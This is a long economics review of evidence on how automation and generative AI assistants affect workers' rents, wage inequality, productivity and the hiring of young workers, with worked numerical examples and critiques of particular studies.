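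The worker in the example would rather accept 24 than lose the job, and the firm would rather pay 24 than buy the machine. Agreeing on 24 would avoid the waste, although the worker would still lose most of the rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that firms and workers can't make this bargain. A union contract or licensing rule may fix the wage, or the firm may be paying extra to discourage slacking. In the bargaining formula given earlier, the threat of a machine lowers pay, which can remove rents without wasting resources because the worker usually stays. Here pay can't fall, so the firm replaces the worker, which removes the rent and also wastes resources.

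Automation can therefore reduce inequality among workers with the same qualifications by eliminating their better-paid jobs. If five of them earn 20 and five earn 30, and a machine can do any of their jobs for 25, firms automate only the jobs that pay 30. If the five people who lose those jobs find work at 20, all ten then earn the same.

American wages roughly followed this pattern. For every 10 percentage points of tasks that a group lost to automation, pay in the lower part of the group fell about 16 percent relative to less exposed groups. Between the 70th and 90th percentiles, it fell 25 to 30 percent. At the very top, it fell only about as much as at the bottom, which Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to well-paid tasks that machines couldn't do. This pattern may help explain why pay differences among workers without degrees stopped growing and then narrowed after the 1990s, while those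 among graduates kept growing.

A narrowing like this could have other causes, so they also checked whether people had moved out of jobs that pay rents. Because rents are hard to distinguish from rewards for ability, they used several measures. One is how much pay people lose when they are laid off and find another job, which compares each person's pay with their own earlier pay. Another is how rarely people quit, since few leave a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. On every measure, the groups that lost more tasks moved further away from high-rent jobs. The estimates imply that the automated jobs paid 19 to 45 percent more than the workers could earn elsewhere, with a central estimate of 35 percent. Adjusting for working conditions changed the results very little.

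### What the lost rents add up to

To extend these comparisons to the whole economy, Acemoglu and Restrepo use a model in which displaced workers compete for other people's jobs, so a machine that replaces machinists can also lower truck drivers' pay. They estimate that automation explains 52 percent of the rise in inequality between the 500 groups from 1980 to 2016. Lower demand for the groups' work accounts for 42 percentage points and lost rents for the other 10.

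Lost rents matter more for the level of pay. In the model, automation raised average real wages by only 0.5 percent over the period, but would have raised them by 4.5 percent without the lost rents. Including lost rents changes the estimated effect for men without college degrees from a 2.4 percent fall to an 8 percent fall, and for women without degrees from a 2.4 percent gain to a 2.2 percent loss.

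Productivity gains nearly vanish as well. Cheaper production raised total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital, by about 3 percent. The movement of workers into less productive jobs took back 60 to 90 percent of that. We can see where this range comes from by ignoring competition between groups, in which case the fraction lost is

ρ / ((1 + ρ) × π),

where ρ is the extra rent in the automated jobs and π is the average cost saving from automating them. With ρ at 0.35 and π at 0.30, the result is 86 percent, close to the full model's 90 percent. With ρ at 0.20 it is 56 percent.

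The range covers uncertainty about rents but not about π, the average saving from automation, for which there is little evidence. Acemoglu and Restrepo took the 30 percent saving from earlier work on industrial robots and applied it to every kind of automation, because they had no comparable data on software or other machines. If the average saving were 60 percent, the fraction lost would fall to 43 percent. The finding that automation removed well-paid jobs is therefore much more secure than the finding that it brought almost no gain in productivity.

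In *Study*, a news report from Acemoglu's university, Dizikes (2026) describes firms as using automation to control wages. We can't infer that motive from the data, because a manager who wanted only to cut costs would also start with the jobs where pay is furthest above the price of a machine. Dizikes also writes that automation caused 52 percent of the growth in income inequality, but the estimate covers only differences between groups' average pay. Katz and Murphy found that sex, education and experience accounted for only about a third of the differences in pay among American workers, so the estimate leaves out much of the inequality.

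The study also doesn't show that owners received what workers lost. Its model assumes that competition passes every saving on to customers and that machines sell for what they cost to make. If a firm had little competition, it could keep the 5 it saves in the example, and power would shift toward its owners, as the Turing Trap predicts. The evidence supports the claim that automation took away jobs that paid workers more than the market otherwise would have. Those jobs often paid more because of unions, licenses or the difficulty of supervising people, so workers lost bargaining power as well as income.

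Acemoglu and Restrepo find that industries with higher rents automated more, which also supports the earlier point that unions can raise pay only so far before a machine becomes cheaper. If the highest-rent jobs were automated first, the damage would have been greatest early on, which could answer part of Card and DiNardo's objection. Acemoglu and Restrepo find some signs that it was, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

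Augmentation looks better in this model. A tool that makes people more productive at tasks they already do has no direct effect on how workers are spread between good and bad jobs, so it doesn't waste resources in the same way. But the model assumes rents are fixed, so it leaves out tools that reduce them while the worker stays in the job, for example by allowing closer monitoring or making the worker easier to replace. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often augmentation weakened workers who kept their jobs.

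### New work since 1940

Automation also can't have been the only change after 1980, because it contributed so little to growth. American total factor productivity rose by about 30 percent between 1980 and 2016. On Acemoglu and Restrepo's main estimates, automation accounts for at most about 1 percentage point of that rise. Nearly all the rest came from other technologies, including better tools for workers and new products that created new tasks.

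David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller trace those new tasks in *New Frontiers* (2024) using the Census Bureau's index of job titles that Americans report, which clerks use to sort people into occupations. They compared editions from 1940 to 2018 to see when titles such as mental-health counselor and wind turbine technician first appeared. Brynjolfsson's figure of 60 percent for people in new occupations comes from an earlier version of this research, but many of the new titles are specialties within much older occupations.

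They then used the text of patents to separate augmentation from automation. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the description of the tasks that people in an occupation performed, and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produced. Both kinds of invention often affected the same occupations, as office computers did, but with opposite effects. Occupations with more augmentation gained more new job titles, and demand for their workers grew. Those with more automation gained fewer new titles, and demand fell.

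Invention might follow demand for an occupation instead of causing it, because growing occupations attract toolmakers. The study therefore uses breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict later inventions, and it still finds that the two kinds of invention have opposite effects. That makes a causal interpretation fairly credible. The classification of inventions is less certain, because a patent's wording can suggest what an invention is for but not how employers used it. Because the study measures employment and total pay in an occupation, it also can't show whether workers became harder to replace.

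This is the most direct evidence that the difference between augmenting and automating matters, and on demand for labor it supports those who prefer augmentation. But the benefits of new work have become less widely shared. From 1940 to 1980, much of the new work was in factory and clerical jobs with middling pay. Since 1980 it has mostly been in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in poorly paid services. Someone finishing high school in 1955 could expect some of the new jobs to suit them and pay reasonably well, but by 1985 most of the well-paid ones were closed to people without a degree.

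Augmentation therefore probably widened the skill premium even as it raised demand for labor overall. This supports part of Agrawal and colleagues' case, but not the stronger claim that augmentation concentrated power more than automation did. The groups that lost the most were those whose tasks machines took over, and no comparable estimate shows a group losing as much because other people got better tools. Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller also find that automation has reduced demand for labor more strongly since 1980 than it did before, while augmentation's positive effect on demand has not grown.

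How well this record predicts the effects of AI depends on whether the same people remain hard to replace. Graduates gained from computers largely because programmers couldn't write rules for their work. Autor, Levy and Murnane gave driving through city traffic and reading handwriting on a check as examples of work that explicit rules couldn't describe, and machines now do both. AI learns many such tasks from examples, so it can replace some of the analysis and writing that earlier computers made more valuable. Different kinds of workers may therefore gain and lose this time, even if losing one's tasks to a machine turns out to have much the same effects as before.

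## Whether AI assistants help weaker or stronger workers more

Generative AI may let a novice do some of what used to take years of practice. Economists have tested this by giving AI assistants to only some workers. In most of these experiments the weaker workers improved more, but in a few studies the stronger workers did. Workers who produce similar amounts also don't necessarily earn similar pay.

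### Customer-support agents

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covers 5,172 support agents at a large American company that sells business software to small firms. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, that suggested replies during each chat, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Most of the rollout happened in late 2020 and early 2021. Training places were scarce, so agents on the same team got the tool in different months, and the economists could compare those who had it with those who didn't.

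The tool raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth showed no clear change. The best agents resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and received slightly lower satisfaction scores, perhaps because they accepted adequate suggestions instead of writing something better themselves. Less experienced agents also gained more. New agents with the tool resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

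Some of this improvement probably came from learning. When technical failures cut off the suggestions, agents who had used the assistant for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely kept this gain. The estimates are imprecise because such failures were rare. The company that built the assistant had trained it to give extra weight to the best agents' chats, so weaker agents were partly learning from their colleagues.

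Managers decided who got that tool first, which leaves some doubt about the comparison. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, avoided this problem by assigning its assistant at random. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half had an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Among the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, access to the tool raised customers' ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale. Among the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and slightly more of their customers came back within three days with the same problem.

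Ni and colleagues think top agents declined because the tool disrupted the way these agents worked. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent about 27 percent more time away from each customer while they answered others. That estimate is statistically weak, but it fits their slower replies and a rise in customers who came back within ten minutes. Too much reliance on AI is an unlikely reason for the decline, because top agents used the suggestions in only 18 percent of their chats, compared with 39 percent for the weakest agents.

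The gain among the weakest agents may be overstated. The average gain for all agents was only 0.04 points. It would have been much larger if the five groups had counted equally, so the weakest agents probably received fewer ratings than the rest. An average of a few ratings depends partly on luck, and agents who were unlucky one month tend to look better the next, with or without AI. Comparing them with agents who lacked the tool may not remove all of this effect.

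### Writing, consulting and a test across education levels

Early experiments in other office jobs gave similar results. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) review several of them in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*. Noy and Zhang (2023) tested 444 college-educated professionals on writing tasks and gave some of them ChatGPT. ChatGPT helped them finish much faster and raised the quality of their writing by 0.45 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average writer ahead of two-thirds of the others. Those who had written worst without ChatGPT improved most.

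Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that AI could do well, it improved the work of the weaker half by about 43 percent and that of the stronger half by 17 percent. If a weaker consultant scored 50 and a stronger one 70 without AI, these gains would raise their scores to about 72 and 82, cutting the gap by about half. On tasks beyond the AI's abilities, consultants could do worse with it than without it. Cui and colleagues combined three field experiments with 4,867 software developers and found that a coding assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by 26 percent, with larger gains for the less experienced.

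All these people were compared with others who already had the same job, which leaves out anyone employers wouldn't have hired for it. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 Argentine adults between 25 and 45 with very different amounts of schooling. The less educated group had finished high school and at most the first half of a further degree. In late 2025 everyone received an email from a fictional boss about a business in trouble, such as a cafeteria, and had to work out the cause from a report and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant that was based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and already had the report.

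Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, both groups did much better and the gap fell to 0.14. Cruces and colleagues used another AI model to grade the answers, which might favor writing by AI, but two economics students graded a tenth of the answers by hand and gave similar scores.

Most of the improvement depended on having the tool. When participants then answered questions about the same case without AI, less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, compared with a gain of 1.24 on the main task, and they were again clearly behind the more educated. People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good answers whether or not they made much effort, but they did well on the later questions only if they had also worked hard. A less educated worker could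 therefore use the tool to do a job that used to require more schooling, but lose most of that ability after leaving the employer who provides it.

### When stronger performers gain more

A field experiment with small businesses in Kenya had the opposite result. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 640 entrepreneurs either a GPT-4-based business mentor on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The entrepreneurs, who ran businesses such as poultry farms and fast-food restaurants, asked the mentor about problems like expanding a shop or motivating employees. It answered each question with three to five suggestions.

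The AI mentor had no clear effect on average revenue and profit. But it lowered them by nearly 10 percent for entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, and may have raised them by about 15 percent for those who had been doing better. The gain is less certain than the loss, although the difference between the two groups is statistically clear. An early draft attributed this difference to weaker entrepreneurs asking about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes it to which advice the entrepreneurs chose to act on, since the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice.

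This study also comes closest to measuring income, because the entrepreneurs kept their own profits, whereas employees who produce more depend on their employers to share the gain. The evidence on earnings from AI advice therefore points toward wider inequality, although two months of results from young businesses in one country can't establish a general rule.

Cruces and colleagues mention a few other exceptions. In a university debating competition, Roldan (2024) found that AI helped the stronger debaters more. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) studied more than 160,000 software developers and found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones, with little evidence that AI helped those early in their careers.

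People have also often cited a materials science paper as evidence that AI mostly helps top scientists. A doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted the paper, "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", in November 2024. MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the paper's data or in the truth of its research. Acemoglu and Autor, whom the student had thanked in a footnote, added that nobody should rely on its findings.

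### Supplying an answer or leaving a choice

The results probably differ partly because some tools supply an answer while others leave the user to judge which answer is right. Suppose an assistant can write a reply worth 8 out of 10. A worker who would have scored 5 alone gains 3 points by sending it, and one who would have scored 7.5 gains half a point. A worker who would have scored 9 gains nothing, and loses a point if they send the assistant's reply to save time. The results for the support agents followed much the same pattern.

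Business advice is different, because the entrepreneur has to choose a suggestion and then carry it out. Suppose half of the mentor's suggestions would raise profit by 20 percent and half would cut it by 30 percent. An entrepreneur who can't tell them apart loses 5 percent on average (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30). One who chooses well nine times out of ten gains 15 percent (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30), so the same advice widens the gap between them. This is more likely with open-ended problems, because AI has no agreed solution to supply and it may take months to find out whether a choice was good.

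This explanation fits the support agents, the Argentine test and the Kenyan businesses. The studies of software developers are harder to explain, because Cui and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about experience from Daniotti and colleagues. It may matter that Cui and colleagues gave developers access to an AI tool in an experiment, while developers elsewhere decide for themselves when and how to use AI. Programming also includes both kinds of task, since AI can supply a short piece of code but someone has to judge whether it suits a large program.

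The pattern could also change as AI improves. Cruces and colleagues cite a model by Benzell and Myers (2026) in which better AI can first raise inequality and then lower it, or do the reverse, depending partly on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. In all the experiments with employees described here, AI helped with part of the work and a person remained responsible for the result. An agent that completes a whole assignment might close the gap between workers entirely, or it might leave workers only the choosing and checking, where experience matters most.

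### Who uses AI, and who uses it well

An experiment can give everyone the same tool, but elsewhere people and their employers decide whether to use one. At Alibaba, the weakest agents used the assistant about twice as often as the strongest. In Argentina, the more educated group was somewhat more likely to have used AI before the experiment (about 77 percent, compared with 68 percent of the less educated).

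The result of the Argentine experiment could reverse if the more educated used AI much more than the less educated. Access to the assistant increased the use of AI by about 70 percentage points in both groups, which implies that each additional user gained roughly 1.8 standard deviations if they were less educated and 1.2 if they were more educated. If 60 percent of the more educated but only 30 percent of the less educated used such a tool at work, the gap between the groups would be about 0.73 standard deviations (0.55 + 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 1.8), compared with 0.55 without AI. On these numbers, AI narrows the gap only if the less educated use it more than two-thirds as much as the more educated.

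People may also need practice to use AI well. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, examined a sample of a million conversations from February of that year. It reported that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, partly because they brought different tasks. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 points after Anthropic also accounted for the model, the purpose and the user's country.

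This suggests that people learn to get more out of AI, but there are other possible explanations. Early users may have already been better at this kind of work, and those who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before February. Claude also judged which conversations were successful. If practice is the reason, early users' advantage may be temporary, since new users can get the same six months of experience. It would last only if early users kept improving or used their head start to get better jobs.

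Experienced users were more likely to work through a task with Claude and less likely to hand it over completely. Programming has been moving from the chat service to automated workflows, which usually involve people less. If other work follows, skill in conversing with an AI may matter less than access to a well-designed system, and employers will usually decide who gets it.

The 20 countries that used Claude most per person accounted for 48 percent of use, adjusted for population, up from 45 percent in Anthropic's previous report. Within the United States, the states that used it least were still catching up, but more slowly than before. At the latest rate, use per person would become roughly equal across states in five to nine years, compared with an earlier estimate of two to five.

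### From similar output to similar pay

The support-agent study shows how little we can infer about pay from output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay or on how many people the company later hired. Managers told them that bonuses for meeting targets, such as chats per hour, made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's take-home pay. The weakest agents may therefore have earned more at first, but the company can raise a target once most agents can meet it.

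Lichtinger adds in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the experiments compare people doing the same task, whereas much pay inequality is between people who do different tasks. At a law firm, a new associate drafts memos while a partner advises clients. AI could make associates more equal to each other and still make partners more valuable than associates. The experiments also give everyone a tool to work with, so they can't show what happens when a firm decides it no longer needs a person to do the task.

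AI can also make it easier to enter a well-paid occupation, which the experiments don't capture either. Lichtinger describes a model he built with Hosseini in which AI has two opposing effects on pay differences. They predict that AI will raise productivity more in occupations that require more expertise, which widens the differences. But AI also reduces the expertise needed to enter those occupations, which narrows the differences. The overall effect depends on which is stronger.

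### Augmentation, automation and simplification

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, estimate the overall effect with a model of the whole American labor market, in which people can change occupations and learn new skills. They distinguish three ways in which AI can change a task:

- Augmentation makes everyone more productive at the task by the same percentage.
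- Automation lets AI do the task instead of a person.
- Simplification reduces the skill that the task requires, which helps people who used to fall short of it.

Althoff and Reichardt define augmentation more narrowly than usual. They would count the extra help that the support assistant gave weaker agents as simplification, though most people would say that the assistant augmented agents.

In the model, people are less productive at a task if they lack some of the skill it requires. If someone is d steps short on a seven-step scale, their output is multiplied by

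exp(−0.044 × d²).

Althoff and Reichardt estimated the number 0.044 from the careers of Americans whom a government survey has followed since 1979. The next table applies the formula to four workers who differ only in how far they fall short in one skill.

| Steps short of the required skill | Output without AI | After augmentation by 20% | After simplification by one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
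| 1 | 96 | 115 | 100 |
| 2 | 84 | 101 | 96 |
| 3 | 67 | 81 | 84 |

Without AI, the fully qualified worker produces 49 percent more than the least qualified worker, and augmentation leaves this gap unchanged. Simplification narrows it to 19 percent because it raises the least qualified worker's output by 25 percent but doesn't change the fully qualified worker's.

Althoff and Reichardt asked several language models to rate what AI could do on about 19,500 tasks from an official database of American occupations. They considered slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. In the moderate case, AI saves workers about 25 percent of their time on an average task and can do 22 percent of tasks alone. The most common change in a task's skill requirement is a fall of one step.

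These ratings are uncertain, but job advertisements give them some support. After 2022, advertisements for occupations with higher simplification ratings began to use fewer specialized terms, compared with advertisements for other occupations.

In the moderate case, average wages rise by 28 percent and the 90–10 wage ratio falls by 24 percent. A worker near the top of the pay scale who earned five times as much as one near the bottom would then earn 3.8 times as much. The ratio falls by 13 percent with slow progress and by 33 percent with rapid progress.

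Simplification accounts for the whole reduction in inequality. If AI only augmented and automated tasks, the 90–10 ratio would rise slightly. Augmentation raises average wages by about 22 percent, and automation adds another 8 percent. Simplification reduces average wages by about 3 percent, because people who do easier tasks learn less from their work. Employers in the model assign tasks to get the most output now and don't consider what their workers might learn.

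The result therefore doesn't support the idea that augmentation, at least as Althoff and Reichardt define it, spreads income. It fits better with Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's view that the effect on income depends on whose skills become less scarce. Althoff and Reichardt also compare simplification to the advice-only AI in Ide and Talamàs's model, which raises the pay of the least knowledgeable workers.

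Workers whose skills used to keep others out of their occupations fall behind. In the model, architecture and engineering are among the occupations that gain the largest share of workers and among those where average pay falls most. Pay rises most for building cleaners, whose work AI does little to simplify.

### When using AI is costly

The estimates so far assume that everyone uses AI. Althoff and Reichardt then add a cost of adopting it, which they infer from a 2024 survey of who was using generative AI at work. The cost is 28 percent of what a worker produces for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly, and 22 percent for the quarter who learn fastest. A firm adopts AI for a worker only if the benefit is greater than this cost.

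With these costs, the 90–10 ratio falls by 15 percent instead of 24, and average wages rise by only 0.3 percent instead of 28. Since average pay hardly changes, the narrower spread means some workers gain while others lose.

The reduction in inequality is thus much less sensitive to adoption costs than wage growth is. The estimated costs are probably too high for the long run, because the model treats not using AI in 2024 as a sign that adoption is expensive, even if a worker's employer hadn't bought it or the worker hadn't yet tried it. Althoff and Reichardt expect the costs to fall and call their estimates of the gains conservative.

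### What competitive wages leave out

Althoff and Reichardt assume that competition makes every firm pay workers exactly what they add to output. Their model has no unemployment and leaves out income from owning capital. It therefore can't show whether AI strengthens or weakens workers' bargaining power, or whether owners gain more than workers do.

The wage formula given earlier, w = o + β(y − o − f), shows the difference. Suppose a novice produces 70 and a veteran 100, both could earn 40 elsewhere, and the employer could make 20 by replacing either one. An assistant then raises the novice's output to 95 and leaves the veteran's unchanged. Because any recruit can now do nearly as well with the same assistant, the employer could make 45 by replacing either worker. With β at 0.5, their pay is as follows.

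| | Output | Pay if it equals output | Pay with bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 70 | 70 | 45 |
| Veteran without AI | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Novice with AI | 95 | 95 | 45 |
| Veteran with AI | 100 | 100 | 47.5 |

Pay becomes more equal in both cases. If pay equals output, the novice gains 25 and the veteran loses nothing. If pay is set by bargaining, the novice gains nothing, the veteran loses 12.5, and the employer keeps 102.5 from the two of them, up from 65. An economist who measured only the pay gap would find that AI had reduced inequality, even though most of the power in this workplace had moved to the employer.

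As in the airline example, both workers would do better if other employers valued experience with the assistant. But even if this raised what they could earn elsewhere from 40 to 50, the employer would keep 92.5, well above the original 65.

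## Who has been hired and paid since ChatGPT

Economists now have several years of records on hiring and pay since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The clearest change is that young people hold fewer jobs in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Pay has changed much less. Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused, and it is even harder to tell whether employers have kept gains like those in the last example.

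### Fewer jobs for young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised in August 2026. They use records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample is a fixed set of firms that used ADP from January 2021 to June 2026 and together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. Using the same firms throughout keeps clients who join or leave ADP from affecting the employment figures, but it excludes new businesses.

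The study sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. It measures exposure using GPT-4's ratings of how much language models could help with each task in an official database, whether or not employers use them for that task.

By June 2026, employment in the sample had grown about 6 percent since ChatGPT's release, and about 4 percent in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of mass job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups, while it rose about 10 percent in the other three. If young workers' employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace with the less exposed ones, there would have been 110 of them for every 100 in 2022. There were 89, a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew about 10 percent in the two most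 exposed groups.

Firms mostly made this change by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which workers quit or were dismissed has fallen since 2022, and young people in the most exposed occupations saw no smaller a fall than those in the least exposed. Cutting hiring probably makes the change easier for employers, because people they never hired have no job there to defend and no union to bargain for them.

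### How Anthropic labels conversations

Exposure combines tasks that AI could take over with tasks it could only help with. To separate the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the Economic Index, for which Anthropic has Claude classify a large sample of its own conversations by task and by how the person used it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes automation as users fully delegating a task, and augmentation as users working on it with the AI. The index labels these conversations "automative" and "augmentative". Each occupation gets a score for each label, based on the share of conversations about its tasks that have that label.

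These scores are weak evidence about demand for labor. Suppose a senior lawyer spends an hour revising a contract with Claude. The conversation is augmentative, but if the lawyer would otherwise have given the contract to a junior associate, the firm now needs less of the associate's time. When a café owner has Claude design a poster, the conversation is automative, but no designer loses work if the owner couldn't have afforded one. Demand for labor depends on whom the employer would otherwise have paid, and the label only describes how one person used AI. Demand also depends on how much more customers buy when the work becomes cheaper, which can't be determined from conversations.

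The index also covers only Claude, and it links conversations to occupations by subject, so a conversation about bookkeeping counts toward bookkeepers even if the user is a student.

### Losses for entrants and gains for established workers

Occupations with a lot of automative use also tend to have a lot of use overall, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues put automation, complementary use (their name for augmentation) and overall use into one regression, which they ran separately for each age group. The table shows how many percentage points faster or slower employment grew in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automation or complementary use. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average. A † marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

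| Age | Automation, March 2025 labels | Complementary use, March 2025 labels | Automation, later labels | Complementary use, later labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8† | +1.6 | −8.4† | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6† | +1.0 | −4.1† | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −1.8† | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4† | −0.8 | +2.4† |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −0.4 | +1.4† |

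Employment losses associated with automation fall mainly on people starting their careers, while the gains associated with complementary use go to people in their forties and older. Suppose an occupation employed 80 people aged 22 to 25 and 240 people aged 41 to 49 in 2022, and scores one standard deviation above average on both automation and complementary use but has average use overall. On the March 2025 estimates, it would have about 7 fewer of the younger workers (about 8 percent) and about 4 more of the older ones (less than 2 percent) than an occupation of the same size that is average on all three measures.

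This fits poorly with the view that augmentation spreads income and bargaining power. In hiring, at least, the gains went to established workers and not to the young. More jobs for experienced workers should also bring them more offers from rival employers, which would strengthen their position in a dispute over pay, while people who can't get a first job in the field have no employer there to bargain with.

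Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, but complements tacit knowledge. They tested this by rating how much each occupation relies on formal education and how much on experience. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the result for experienced workers holds after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation.

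The evidence that complementary use helps workers is also less consistent than the evidence that automation hurts the young. Under the March 2025 labels, young workers' employment grew fastest in some of the occupations with the most complementary use. Under labels from September 2025 to April 2026, the results are mixed, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab likewise finds no clear relationship between augmentation and young workers' employment. The 2.4-point gain for people in their forties appears under both sets of labels, but it is small.

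### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. They call their findings descriptive, and they give several reasons for caution.

Employment in the most and least exposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT. In firms with data going back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when the pandemic favored office work. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, leaving it about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. The pandemic gain had disappeared by late 2022, so the end of the boom can't easily explain the decline after that, but whatever started the decline may have continued to contribute to it.

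In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a note based on data through October 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also compare occupations within the same firm. This removes the effect of anything that affected a firm's whole workforce, such as a fall in its sales. The decline among exposed young workers then becomes significant only in 2024, so they conclude that other causes were at least partly responsible for the earlier losses. In the August revision, the within-firm estimates still point in the same direction but vary more with the choice of sample.

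Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Without it, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 18 points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, the adjustment reduces it from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance. It's hard to know whether to prefer the adjusted or unadjusted estimates. If AI replaces what people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If graduates were struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjusted estimates are more accurate. But a similar gap appears in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, so trouble among graduates can't be the whole explanation.

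The ADP payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations compared with the American economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources give similar figures (23 and 21 points). They differ most in education, health care and public administration. The finding is therefore much stronger for office industries than for the whole economy.

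Rising interest rates are a less convincing explanation, because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the estimates. Remote work is harder to dismiss, because a study by Lambert and Schindler, included in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's review of other research, finds that it can account for the fall in junior hiring in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that study's method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found that AI exposure predicted less junior hiring. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

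The same review describes work by the Budget Lab at Yale, which finds little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment, and by Johnston and Makridis, who find that employment grew in more exposed sectors through 2024. Both results are compatible with the decline among workers aged 22 to 25, who made up only 7.4 percent of employment in the Stanford sample when ChatGPT appeared. Their employment can fall substantially without much effect on the total.

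### Firms that adopted AI

Two large studies come closer to measuring the effect of AI itself by comparing firms that adopted it with firms that didn't. They reach different conclusions about young workers.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up fewer than 4 percent of the firms but employed about 16 percent of the workers. Junior employment at adopters moved in parallel with that at other firms from 2015 until early 2023, when it began to fall behind. After six quarters it was about 9 percent behind, while senior employment continued to grow. As in the payroll data, the cause was mainly slower hiring.

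According to their model, AI can help novices most in experiments and still reduce the number of novices firms want, because it takes over some of the simplest tasks and lets each junior do more of the rest. Both effects reduce the number of juniors a firm needs, unless customers want much more of the product or juniors can move into work that seniors used to do. In job advertisements, adopting firms dropped tasks that AI could do from junior positions but did not measurably shift senior tasks to juniors. The novice in the earlier bargaining example may therefore not get the job.

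*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, in 11 exposed occupations including software developers, accountants and teachers, and linked their answers to official records of jobs and pay. Employment of young people had fallen in several of these occupations, as in the United States, but no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged it. Even if chatbot use had the largest negative effect the estimates allow, lowering young workers' share of employment by 0.33 percentage points at these workplaces, it would explain only 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the total fall of about 0.6.

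Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as adoption. A firm that recruits a specialist to build AI into its operations may well be planning to automate some of that work, whereas an employer that encourages staff to use chatbots is mostly giving them a tool. If so, both results could be right, and together they would suggest that automation cuts junior hiring more than augmentation does. This is speculative, because neither study has data on which tasks firms automated, and firms that recruit AI specialists are larger and differ in other ways. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before many firms used AI agents.

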